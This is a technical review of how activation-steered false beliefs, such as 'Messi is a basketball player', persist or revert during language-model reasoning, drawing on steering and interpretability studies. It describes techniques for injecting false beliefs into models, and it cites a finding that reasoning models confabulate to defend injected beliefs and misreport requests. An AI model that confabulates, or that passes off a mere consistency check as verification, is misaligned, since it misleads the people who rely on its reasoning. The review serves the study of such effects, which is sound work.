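# Persistence and self-correction of activation-steered beliefs during chain-of-thought reasoning

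## What steering a belief means, and what counts as persistence

Activation steering adds a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to a language model's internal activations while it runs, to change what the model writes. The model's weights and the user's question stay the same. Researchers use steering to shift a model's tone or topic, and can also use it to push the model towards a false claim.

A model that correctly identifies Lionel Messi as a footballer will say that the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is implausible, because free throws belong to basketball. Under steering, the model writes that Messi is a basketball player and calls the sentence plausible. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports this false premise in a real model, produced by steering the answer the model was heading for rather than Messi's sport. Ten sentences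 later, the model might still be reasoning from the premise, or it might have gone back to treating Messi as a footballer, with or without explaining the change.

### Tokens, layers and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Each layer adds its result to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The model uses the final state of this vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one of the likelier tokens to the text and repeats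 the process.

Information therefore flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. What the model computes at "Messi" can affect what it writes at the end of the sentence. Once the model has written "Messi is a basketball player", that sentence becomes input for everything it writes afterward, just like the user's question.

A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, write a short one when the prompt asks for it. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, in which the model often questions its earlier steps with phrases like "wait, no". A false belief that persists through one sentence in an instruction-tuned model may be much less likely to persist through several pages of a reasoning model's checking.

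### The steering vector and the probe

The basic operation is one addition:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the residual stream at one layer and one token, *v* is the steering vector, and α sets the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The later layers then run as usual on *h′* instead of *h*.

The vector has to come from somewhere. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, took it from a single pair of prompts: they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Later methods, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) recounts, average over many examples, which gives a more robust vector. For a belief, the usual recipe is the difference of means:

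*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation over examples of one kind (true statements, say) and μ₋ the average over examples of the opposite kind. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, used 800 examples from each of three question-answering collections, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones, and recorded the activations at the last token of each answer. Whatever correct and wrong answers have in common cancels in the subtraction. What differs between them on average remains, and this is the belief direction. Unfortunately the remainder can include more than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any usable set of examples, being true will coincide with properties such as being true and easy to check online.

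A belief probe runs the same idea in reverse and reads the activations without changing them. The simplest kind computes a score

*s* = *w*·*h*

that is, it multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in a weight vector *w* and sums the products. A high score counts as "the model takes this to be true". Researchers can fit *w* by training a small classifier or can reuse the difference of means as *w*. Cox and colleagues do the latter, and also divide by the lengths of the two vectors so that only their angle matters.

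Put the two formulas together and the score after steering is

*w*·*h′* = *w*·*h* + α(*w*·*v*)

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, with μ₊ = (3, 1) and μ₋ = (1, 2). Then *v* = (2, −1). Let the probe use the same vector, and let *h* = (1, 2), which scores 0. Steering with α = 2 gives *h′* = (5, 0), which scores 10. That score would indicate a firm belief even if no later layer used the change. The score at the steered location follows from the arithmetic alone, so evidence that the model uses the change has to come from later probe readings and text.

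A common control, the orthogonal baseline, steers with an equally long vector at right angles to *w*. By the same arithmetic, adding this vector leaves the score at that spot unchanged. It still disturbs the model, so the baseline measures how much the answers change from disturbance alone.

### A thin sense of "belief"

"Belief" here means a state that the model's answers and inferences depend on, with no claim about consciousness or understanding. People disagree about whether the word suits language models at all, although Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find it useful for describing highly capable ones.

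Even a belief in the thin sense has to meet some requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein list four: a belief-like representation should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to decide what to write. These requirements apply at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss whether a model's beliefs should stay stable during a conversation, but they leave the question open, partly because nobody had developed good ways to measure that stability.

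The model's original belief could also mean two things. One is stored knowledge, which the weights supply when someone asks a plain factual question. The other is momentary belief, which a probe reads at a given token while the model is writing. Yang and Jia collected cases in which the two differ. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City may name Hillary Clinton, even though it gives a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. Their probes did poorly at telling such wrong answers from right ones, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract the answer. So a model that drops a steered belief returns to whatever it would have believed without steering, which may not be true. In the Messi case that belief is true, which makes the example convenient but slightly too favorable.

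A single direction also may not hold the whole of a belief. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering as a change in the model's belief in a concept, but leaves open whether part of that belief lies elsewhere in the activations. If it does, a push along *v* could make the model write "basketball" while leaving intact much of what it represents about Messi the footballer, which it could then use in later sentences.

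### Five outcomes

Suppose the push has worked, at least for a moment. The answer can then go several ways, and experiments have to tell them apart.

| Outcome | What happens | The Messi example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Later steps and the final answer follow the injected belief | "Messi is a basketball player. Basketball players shoot free throws, so the sentence is plausible." |
| Silent reversion | The model goes back to its original belief without comment | "Messi is a basketball player. Footballers take free kicks, not free throws, so for Messi the sentence is implausible." |
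| Announced self-correction | The model goes back and says so | "Messi is a basketball player. Wait, that's not right, he plays football. The sentence is implausible." |
| Changed answer without supporting reasoning | The reasoning keeps the original belief and the answer does not | "Messi is a footballer, and footballers do not shoot free throws. The sentence is plausible." |
| General breakdown | The text stops making sense | "Messi the throw is the the player of plausible." |

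Counting only final answers would score the first and fourth rows as equal successes. Cox and colleagues separate them by checking, for every answer that steering has flipped, whether all the stated premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. An answer with a false premise and a conclusion that follows is confabulation, which is how persistence usually appears when the injected belief is false. If the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow, the answer is a case of non-entailment, the fourth row. Steering has then changed the answer but not the written reasoning, which is poor evidence that the model ever reasoned from the new belief. Cox and colleagues call answers that fail both checks hallucination. These become more common as steering gets stronger, and at the highest strengths they become hard to distinguish from breakdown.

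If steering disrupts a model so much that it answers yes-or-no questions at random, about half its answers will flip, which can be mistaken for a successful change of belief. A flip rate near 50 per cent therefore means little without comparison to the orthogonal baseline.

Silent reversion is also hard to separate from announced self-correction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of errors planted in written reasoning (no steering involved), describes a logic problem with a planted claim that "not true" equals true. The model computes with the correct value and never mentions the claim. The automatic grader was instructed to count such cases as self-correction, on the view that the model had overridden the error. A human study of 500 items supported the view that the model had bypassed the error instead, and found that this instruction was the main reason the grader counted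 too many self-corrections. Claims that models "correct themselves" after steering therefore depend a good deal on whether the grader requires an explicit "wait".

Persistence is also relative to the length of the text. A one-sentence answer leaves no room for reversion, and a model that describes Messi as a basketball player for five sentences may revert in the sixth. It also matters whether the steering has stopped. If the researcher adds the vector at every token, the belief is reinforced throughout, so its survival shows less about the model's memory than it would if the vector had been added only once.

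### Why the next few words are not enough

Much of the interest in these outcomes comes from belief probes. A probe might pick up a pattern that merely accompanies a belief, so researchers steer along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. They take a change as a sign that the model uses what the probe detects. But the answer can change even if the belief doesn't. A vector that makes "basketball" a more likely next word will pass a test that checks only the next word. If the vector has changed a belief, the model should also go on to describe Messi playing on a court and shooting at a hoop, and treat his World Cup medal as surprising.

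In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each state, a task where the consequences of an edit can be worked out exactly. They then edited the activations behind one written state without changing the visible text. In 80 per cent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 per cent in the other, the next state the model wrote was the one that follows from the edited value, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed with it, so the model was computing from the edited value.

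Ordinary steering gave different results. Shih and colleagues added vectors that made models put verbs into the past tense or translate English into Spanish, and the answers changed as intended. But the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the change that a natural prompt produces at the same place, and at natural size they had almost no effect. When the researchers subtracted the vector at a slightly later layer, its task-specific effect vanished, so the model had not turned the added vector into a lasting state of its own. They tested only a few selected tasks, all lexical, but the results show that a changed answer is consistent with more than one account of what happened inside the model.

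Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing persistence itself in *Same Answer, Different Future*, which studies beliefs about a coin's bias. They showed a model a record of tosses and added a vector once, at the record's last few tokens, so that the model predicted heads as if the record had been different. After sixteen new tosses, two 8-billion-parameter models kept at most 12 and 24 per cent of the steered difference, compared with 42 and 43 per cent for beliefs formed from real records. A neutral passage of the same length about a town library left the steered belief in place, so the new evidence undid it, not the added distance from the steered tokens. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the steered belief about as well as a natural one. The predictions made before the new tosses did not distinguish these cases. However, the models answered without any written reasoning, and they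 had only just learned the coin's bias, so they had no stored knowledge about it that could counteract the steering.

Beliefs that researchers install by other means show the same gap between first and later answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put false claims in a model's prompt, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model readily used these claims in code and estimates, but often gave them up when a second model argued against them. False facts that the researchers trained into the weights withstood such arguments much better.

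### What researchers have steered instead

The direct test would steer one factual belief in a reasoning model at one point and follow the chain of thought to its end. Few experiments come close to this. Yang and Jia deliberately excluded reasoning models because these already retract often and explore alternatives freely. Work on steering reasoning models has mostly targeted habits of reasoning rather than beliefs about the world. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), for example, cites successes with uncertainty, backtracking and reflection. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) injects a belief about what the user has asked for and finds that the chain of thought confidently misreports the request. But an ordinary steering vector, tried across layers and strengths, did not reproduce the effect, so the result is weak evidence about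 the kind of steering described here.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from substitutes for steering a belief. The loosest substitute is steering the topic. Turner and colleagues steered a model towards weddings and it talked about weddings, whatever the prompt, but a model can write about basketball for a page without believing anything false about Messi. Steering the expected answer, as Cox and colleagues did, is closer to steering a belief, since the model often has to invent a fact to reach that answer. However, the researcher chooses only the answer ("plausible"), not the fact. Yang and Jia steered the model's confidence in an answer it had already given. This bears most directly on self-correction, because it can make the model doubt "Messi is a basketball player" or stand by it, but the model has already stated the false claim before the steering begins.

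## How one intervention can affect later tokens

Suppose a model has written "Messi is a", and a researcher adds a vector for basketball once, at the word "a". The model writes "basketball player", and the researcher doesn't change its activations again. Fifty tokens later, the model may still be reasoning about a basketball player. A transformer has only a few ways to carry the vector's effect that far.

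### From the steered token to later ones

The researcher adds α*v* to the residual stream after layer ℓ at the steered token's position, *s*. The layers up to ℓ have already run at *s*, so the addition does not change their results there. Every layer above ℓ computes its results from an altered vector, and "basketball" ends up as the most likely next word.

That first word is the only one the altered vector can influence directly. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out, any effect on another position has to pass through at least one attention head. A head is one of several units that run side by side in an attention layer. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update a later token *t*, the head compares the query of *t* with the keys of *t* and all earlier tokens. The better the match with token *j*, the larger the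 attention weight *a*ₜⱼ, and the weights add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values *u*ⱼ:

*o*ₜ = Σⱼ *a*ₜⱼ *u*ⱼ

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. After steering at *s*, the cache holds the usual keys and values for *s* in layers up to ℓ and altered ones in the layers above. The altered entries normally stay in the cache until the answer ends.

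In layer ℓ + 1, the altered value is *u*ₛ + α*Wv*, where *W* is the matrix the head uses to compute values. (This leaves out the rescaling that models apply before each layer.) If the attention weights stay the same, the head's output at *t* changes by

*a*ₜₛ · α*Wv*

A long steering vector can therefore have almost no effect on a later token that gives *s* little attention. The direction *Wv* is the same for every prompt. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering models towards or away from refusing requests, isolates this term and finds that in some heads it corresponds to recognizable words, even where the steering vector does not. In later layers, the change at *s* is no longer just α*v*, because the layers in between have altered it.

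Steering also alters the keys, which can raise or lower the attention that *s* later receives. When *Knowledge Packs* (2026) added differences to both the keys and the values in the cache, the share of coherent answers dropped to 27 per cent. Changing only the values steered the model, and doing so in the middle third of the layers was enough for the full effect. Models of this type mark a token's position by rotating its key, so combining keys from different positions produces nonsense. This mixing probably caused the failure, since *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes both keys and values at a single token and reports stable results. Activation steering avoids the problem because the model computes and rotates the altered key itself.

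Shih and colleagues' experiments on tracking a state through a series of moves show that an edit's effect can depend mostly on one attention link to the edited token or be spread across many components, even when the edits are closely related. In one version of their puzzle, blocking a single attention link in layer 22, from the edited token to the place where the model computes the next state, removed 94 per cent of the effect. In the other version, no single component accounted for more than 24 per cent, and blocking four links together removed about 69 per cent.

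### Repair across layers

The layers above ℓ may undo part of the change before the model writes another word. McGrath and colleagues found a similar response, known as the Hydra effect, when they removed information from a 7-billion-parameter model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. When they did this to attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the score of the model's preferred word. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer, whose contribution grew. The rest came from late feed-forward networks (the small networks that process each token separately), which normally lower the leading word's score and now lowered it less. The experiment removed information, whereas steering adds it, so the 70 per cent figure can't be assumed to apply to steering.

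Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, come closer to that case. In five of seven model families, they found that each layer tends to write a vector partly opposed to what the previous layer has just written. When they scaled up the previous layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, in roughly straight-line proportion. The response also depends on the direction of the change. If a vector *d* lies along a direction where the next layer responds with λ*d*, what remains afterward is

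*d* + λ*d* = (1 + λ)*d*

Among the directions that mattered most, λ clustered around −1, which cancels the vector, and around 0.5, which lengthens it by half. A belief direction could fall in either group or between them. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the cancellation explains why effective steering often needs such large vectors, since the cancellation begins to weaken once the previous layer's contribution has more than doubled. But they tested no steering vectors, and two of the seven model families, GPT-2 and Phi, did not show the pattern.

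The clearest example of an edited belief reverting between layers comes from a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on sequences of Othello moves and fitted probes that read the state of each square from its activations. They then changed the activations at the latest move so that the probe read one disc as the opposite color. They made this edit at the fourth layer and every layer after it, because they expected later layers to undo a single-layer edit by drawing on board information it had not changed. The model's predicted moves then matched the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In one example they followed layer by layer, the probe read the flipped disc as its original color again at the next layer. The model stopped restoring the disc only after they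 had repeated the edit at later layers.

All this happens while the model processes one token, whereas recovery across tokens involves new text. If a model has written "basketball player", its layers did not repair the push, at least for that word, and any later return to football is recovery across tokens. Probe readings can separate the two cases. If the score falls between layer ℓ and the top layer at *s*, the layers are repairing the change. If the score is still high at the top layer and falls over the following positions, the recovery is across tokens. An experiment in which steering never changes the text may show only repair across layers, which should not be counted as self-correction.

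### Three carriers of the injected belief

After the steered token, a model can keep the injected belief because of the cache or the text it has written, or because a researcher keeps adding the vector.

Altered cache entries can affect later tokens even when the text doesn't express the steered belief. In the coin experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues, the belief persisted through a passage about a town library. Neither that passage nor the record of tosses expressed it, so the cache must have carried it.

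Written text can carry an effect forward without altered activations. A model that was never steered might continue from "Messi is a basketball player" to courts and free throws. An effect can pass from the cache to the text within a few words. Shih and colleagues also let their model write its own sequence of states and edited one of them internally. In the better-behaved version of the puzzle, the model followed the edited branch about 86 per cent of the time at each of the next three states. The cache probably produced the first of these. After that, the written state would have been enough to keep the model on the same branch, but the experiment did not separate the two influences.

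The third carrier is renewed injection, in which the vector is added again at later tokens. Turner and colleagues added their vector at only some positions, and contrasted this with an earlier method, inference-time intervention, which adds the same vector at every position. With every-position steering, each new token receives the vector and also attends to the altered cache entries of earlier tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* warns that small changes can compound in this way until the text deteriorates, and changes the cache only once to avoid this. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, uses an intermediate schedule, adding a vector only at paragraph breaks to make reasoning models get on with a solution instead of doubting it. On a set of grade-school math problems, this shortened a small model's output by 46 per cent, with a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy.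 *VERS* targets a habit of reasoning, but the same schedule could renew a belief at the start of each paragraph.

The interpretation of a persistent belief depends on what carries it. If the cache does, the model has kept something of the internal change, but if the text does, the model is being consistent with its own words, as it might be with a false sentence that a user had typed.

### Two restoring forces

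A model's stored knowledge works against a steered belief. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced where a model recalls a fact by running it three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model worked normally and answered "Seattle". In the second, they added noise to the tokens of the subject's name ("The Space Needle"), and the model usually no longer gave the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, in layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of that recovery came from the feed-forward networks in the middle layers. Attention in higher layers then copied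 the result to the end of the prompt.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the same process by blocking attention links. They describe three steps:

1. The early feed-forward networks enrich the last token of the subject's name with many facts about the subject.
2. Attention brings the relation in question (which sport, which city) to the last token of the prompt.
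3. In higher layers, the last token uses the relation to extract the matching fact from the enriched name.

Blocking the last token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. The information the model adds to the name's vector is not specific to the question. For example, "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" could be decoded from the vector at the end of "Joe Montana" before any of them was needed.

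When a steered model writes "Messi" again twenty tokens later, its early layers can retrieve football again because the same weights process each mention. Later tokens can then take the fact from the new mention instead of from the steered position. The altered cache entries exist only above layer ℓ, so in the layers up to ℓ, the model computes exactly what an unsteered model would compute at the new mention from the same text. Steering can therefore interfere with retrieval in those layers only through the words already written, but if the model retrieves the sport in higher layers, the altered cache entries can interfere too.

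None of these recall experiments involved steering or a second mention of the subject, so fresh retrieval in a steered answer is an inference from them, though a fairly safe one because the weights do not change during an answer. How much retrieval happens below ℓ is less certain. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward networks are important in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more in Qwen models, which many steering experiments use.

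Sentences that check the claim can also move the model back toward the correct belief. A model might write, "Let me check: Messi won the World Cup with Argentina." Repeating the name gives the model another chance to retrieve football, and the sentence adds a fact that does not fit basketball. But a check can just as easily support the injected belief. "Messi is a basketball player, and basketball players shoot free throws, so this is consistent" looks like verification but only checks for consistency with the model's own earlier sentence.

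A model may start checking its work even when it has made no mistake. In 1,000 math solutions by a small reasoning model, Vitenko found that the model would already have given the right answer before 43 per cent of the paragraphs that opened with a phrase such as "Wait". The check left the answer unchanged in 97 per cent of those cases. The model tended to start checking once it had an answer, right or wrong. This suggests that a reasoning model would often check a steered claim too, but as a matter of routine. Whether the check restores the original belief then depends on whether it brings in a fact from outside the steered text.

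### An illustration with invented numbers

A toy model shows how these influences can combine. Let *L* be the log-odds of the injected belief, where zero means even odds and higher numbers mean a more likely belief. Suppose

*L* = −3 + 8*a* + *n*

where *a* is the share of attention that the current token gives to steered positions, and *n* is the number of sentences in the answer that support the belief minus the number that contradict it. The −3 stands for stored knowledge. The term 8*a* imitates the formula for a single head, in which the effect of the vector grows in proportion to attention. The probability of the belief is 1/(1 + *e*^−*L*).

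| Situation | *a* | *n* | *L* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Just after steering once | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Later, with one supporting sentence | 0.1 | 1 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Later, with four supporting sentences | 0.1 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Steering at every token, one net contradiction | 0.6 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Steering at every token, two net contradictions | 0.6 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

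The third and fourth rows describe the same single intervention after attention to the steered token has dropped by the same amount. In one row the belief has mostly gone, and in the other it is as strong as at the start because the generated text, rather than the cache, now sustains it.

The model writes those sentences itself, so chance early in the reasoning affects whether the belief persists. At a probability of 0.86, the next sentence will probably support the belief and raise *n*. If attention drops to 0.1 after only one supporting sentence, the probability falls to 0.23, and the next sentence will probably contradict the belief. This returns *n* to zero and lowers the probability to 0.10. If the model writes four supporting sentences before attention drops, it will probably write a fifth. The same steering vector on the same prompt could therefore produce a belief that persists in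 some samples and reverts in others, with few cases in between.

Steering at every position holds *a* at 0.6, so the belief persists without support from the text, even after one net contradiction. But two net contradictions bring it below even odds. A model that wrote enough true sentences could therefore recover while the steering is still running, without any special mechanism for detecting the steering.

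The numbers are invented, and the formula is simplified. Real attention is spread over many heads and layers, and only experiments can show how fast attention to a steered token falls. Some sentences also affect the belief more than others, so one "wait, that's wrong" might cancel several supporting sentences. The fixed −3 treats the influence of stored knowledge as constant, but a new mention of Messi would probably strengthen it for a while.

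### Telling the carriers apart

Suppose a model steered at every position has written four sentences describing Messi as a basketball player. All three carriers then favor the belief, so its persistence does not show which of them matter. Researchers can separate their effects by removing one or two carriers at a time and letting the model continue.

Researchers can first stop steering and keep the cache. The model then continues with its altered cache entries and the four sentences it has written, but new tokens no longer receive the vector. If the belief disappears at once, it depended on continued injection, and its long survival until then is weak evidence that the model had adopted it. If it persists, the cache, the text, or both are sustaining it. Following the answer for some distance helps because most of the recent tokens are steered at first, and their share of the attention may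 shrink only gradually.

The next test is to stop steering and recompute the cache from the text. The researcher gives the prompt and the four sentences to the unsteered model, which builds a clean cache from them. This is a form of prefilling. If the belief persists with the clean cache, the words alone can sustain it. If it persisted with the old cache but disappears with the new one, the altered entries were necessary. In the toy model, *a* is 0.1 for the old cache and 0 for the new one. Four sentences give 0.86 with the old cache and 0.73 with the new one, while one sentence gives 0.23 and 0.12. A single answer can't reveal differences of that size, so the comparison needs many continuations from the same point.

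Finally, researchers can replace the four sentences with others and keep adding the vector while the model processes the replacement and continues from it. If the belief persists after neutral sentences, that would show that the vector can sustain it without support from the text. If the belief disappears, that would show that the vector had depended on the sentences it produced. Using statements that Messi is a footballer makes the test harder, and the number needed before the model returns to the correct belief gives a rough measure of the vector's strength. The replacement should match the original in length and style, because otherwise the model may be reacting to an abrupt change in the writing. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) uses both prefilling and matched replacement text, though it steers towards irrelevant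 topics rather than false beliefs.

A belief might persist both with a clean cache and with neutral text under continued steering. In that case, the written words and the vector are each sufficient to sustain it, and a researcher who ran only one of the tests could wrongly conclude that only the words, or only the vector, contributed.

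## Steering at a single token or only in the prompt

If a researcher adds the steering vector once and then stops, any effect on later tokens must come through the cache or the text rather than from repeated injection. Among experiments of this kind, Yang and Jia's study of retraction comes closest to steering a belief, although the belief is about an answer the model has just given rather than about the world.

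### Wrong answers the model could refute

Yang and Jia asked three instruction-tuned models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B, two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other names a little-known parent and asks for their child, who is a celebrity. They then questioned each model separately about its answers and kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. They also kept correct answers that the model could confirm. In the test, the model received the question and its earlier answer and continued writing from there.

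A retraction is an immediate acknowledgment that the answer is wrong, whether or not a better answer follows. A larger model, Llama3.3-70B, labeled which continuations contained a retraction, and its labels matched human judgment in 77 of 80 checks.

Without steering, the models rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama3.1-8B retracted 26 per cent of them on the birthplace questions and 15 per cent on the celebrity questions. The other two models retracted between 1.5 and 13 per cent. These rates depend heavily on wording, since two rephrasings of the birthplace question gave Llama3.1-8B rates of 46 and 6 per cent.

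The belief probes help explain why the models so often stood by answers they could refute. Yang and Jia had trained them on unrelated questions, yet they predicted retraction far better than correctness, and this predictive power emerged in the middle layers. So the models mostly stood by wrong answers that they took to be right at that moment. (The choice of examples contributes to this gap, because every wrong answer in the collection is one that the model gave despite knowing better.)

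Uncertainty does not explain the pattern. Yang and Jia tried three measures of it, based on how spread out the model's word probabilities were and how much its answers varied over repeated attempts. These measures ranked a retracted answer above one the model stood by 51 to 53 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50 per cent. In a larger model, Llama3.1-70B, the probes again predicted retraction better than correctness, though less strongly than in the smaller models.

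### Steering towards "wrong" and towards "right"

The steering vector comes from the same unrelated questions. Yang and Jia added or subtracted it only at the last token of the answer, but at several layers (6 to 14 of 32 in Llama3.1-8B, and 8 to 30 in Olmo2-7B). They used ten wrong answers to choose the layers and strengths, looking for the smallest change that worked and kept the writing natural. At twice the chosen strength, Olmo2-7B often wrote "Nope" immediately after the name.

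Steering towards "this answer is wrong" made all three models retract more than 70 per cent of all answers in both question sets. Steering towards "this answer is right" reduced the share of wrong answers they retracted to 3 per cent or less.

After steering towards "wrong", a retraction is a sign that the injected belief has persisted, rather than of self-correction. This is an easy test when the answer is wrong, because the vector pushes the same way as the model's stored knowledge, and a harder one when the answer is correct and the two conflict. Llama3.1-8B retracted about 3 per cent of its correct birthplace answers without steering and about 87 per cent with it, calculated from the retraction figures that Yang and Jia report. The injected belief therefore usually overrode stored knowledge for a sentence or so. The judge looked only for an explicit denial, so a retraction supported by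 an invented birthplace (confabulation) counts the same as one given without a reason.

Training can make a model harder to steer. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B to say after each answer whether it was correct. The fine-tuned model rejected 85 per cent of its wrong birthplace answers. Steering it towards "right", with the original vector and strength, lowered this to 28 per cent, whereas the same steering had made the model retract almost nothing before fine-tuning. On the celebrity questions, the rate fell only from 90 to 58 per cent, though steering more layers lowered it to 23. Yang and Jia did not test reasoning models, which have had much more training in checking their work.

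### How one push changes the continuation

Part of the effect comes from how steering changes the next token. After giving a name, a model can end its answer with a full stop or say more about the person. Steering towards "right" made the models stop more often, which removed any chance to retract the answer. Steering towards "wrong" made them continue, typically with the person's birthplace or profession, which is the information needed to check the answer.

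To separate this from a change in belief, Yang and Jia added "is" after the answer so that the model had to continue writing ("Hillary Clinton is..."). The table gives the percentage of wrong birthplace answers that each model retracted.

| Model | Continuation | No steering | Towards "wrong" | Towards "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | free | 26 | 93 | 1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | after "is" | 57 | 97 | 32 |
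| Qwen2.5-7B | free | 11 | 84 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | after "is" | 10 | 90 | 3 |
| Olmo2-7B | free | 13 | 76 | 0 |
| Olmo2-7B | after "is", stronger vector | 7 | 58 | 0 |

For Llama3.1-8B, adding "is" after the answer more than doubled retraction without any steering. It also weakened steering towards "right", under which the model now retracted a third of its wrong answers instead of almost none. Much of the earlier near-zero rate therefore came from answers that ended early, which is not evidence that the model would reason from the injected belief. In Olmo2-7B, the original steering strength of 1.5 no longer worked once "is" followed the answer, and Yang and Jia had to raise it to 5. They conclude that the weaker vector had acted mainly on the next token.

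The effect of steering towards "wrong" mostly remains under this control in Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so something beyond the next token must have changed. One candidate is attention from the last token of the answer to the answer's own tokens, which rose by 3 to 4 percentage points after steering towards "wrong" and fell slightly after steering towards "right".

Yang and Jia tested whether this shift matters by copying parts of a steered run into an unsteered one. They first copied the attention weights of the 48 heads that had changed most. With "is" in place, Llama3.1-8B retracted 59 per cent of its wrong birthplace answers, hardly more than the 57 per cent without steering. Copying only the value vectors at the last token of the answer raised the rate to 98 per cent, as much as full steering. Without "is", the rate was only 54 per cent with the copied values, against 93 per cent with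 full steering, which fits the view that full steering also acts directly on the next word.

The experiment shows that an injected belief can pass through the cache. With no steering at "is" or afterward, and with ordinary text, the altered values at one earlier token were enough to make the model retract. The results were less uniform outside Llama. In Qwen2.5-7B, copied values reproduced the full effect on the birthplace questions but only about half of it on the celebrity questions. In Olmo2-7B, they worked better than full steering.

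The altered values may not contain a new judgment about the answer. When Shih and colleagues subtracted their vectors at a later layer, the steering effect vanished in all fourteen cases unless they did so late in the network, around layers 18 to 25. If belief vectors behave similarly, the cache entries in most layers hold the researcher's vector itself, and that vector affects later tokens. The model would then retract its answer because of the vector, without having reassessed the answer.

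### A mistake in a calculation

Retraction takes only a sentence, so it doesn't test whether the belief persists through a chain of reasoning. Yang and Jia ran one smaller test on worked solutions, using 188 grade-school math problems that Llama3.1-8B had got wrong. GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token in each solution. Yang and Jia then steered Llama towards "wrong" at that token and the nine before it, in layers 0 to 18, and let it finish the solution.

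In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file when a restart interrupts the download at 40 per cent, and she has to start over. The model had written that she must download the remaining 60 per cent. After steering, it added that she has to restart from the beginning, then counted the whole file again.

With this steering, 38 per cent of the solutions ended with the correct answer. Steering towards "right" at the same tokens also produced a correct answer in 18 per cent of cases, which suggests that almost any disturbance near the mistake can lead some solutions to the correct answer. Without steering, none were correct, because the collection contained only failures. The "20%" in Yang and Jia's main text matches the gap between the two steered conditions, not the share of solutions that ended correct. That 20-point gap is a fairer estimate of what the belief direction contributed, although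 steering along an orthogonal direction would have been a better measure of the effect of disturbance.

The test also relied on GPT-4.1 to find the mistake beforehand, which is help a model would not normally get, and the steering pushed the model toward the truth. The test shows that steering at ten tokens can change the result of a multi-step calculation, but it doesn't show that a false belief would last as long against correct arithmetic.

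### Steering only the prompt

In 2023, Turner and colleagues added their vector only at a chosen position in the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given "I hate you because" and a vector for love, GPT-2-XL continued with "you are so beautiful". With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of its completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent normally. A completion counted if it contained even one such word, so the figure does not measure whether the model stayed on the topic.

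Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering throughout the answer with adding a vector only at the last token of the prompt, or only at that token and the next four. They tested four models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters on five behaviors, none of which is a factual belief: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting a final answer.

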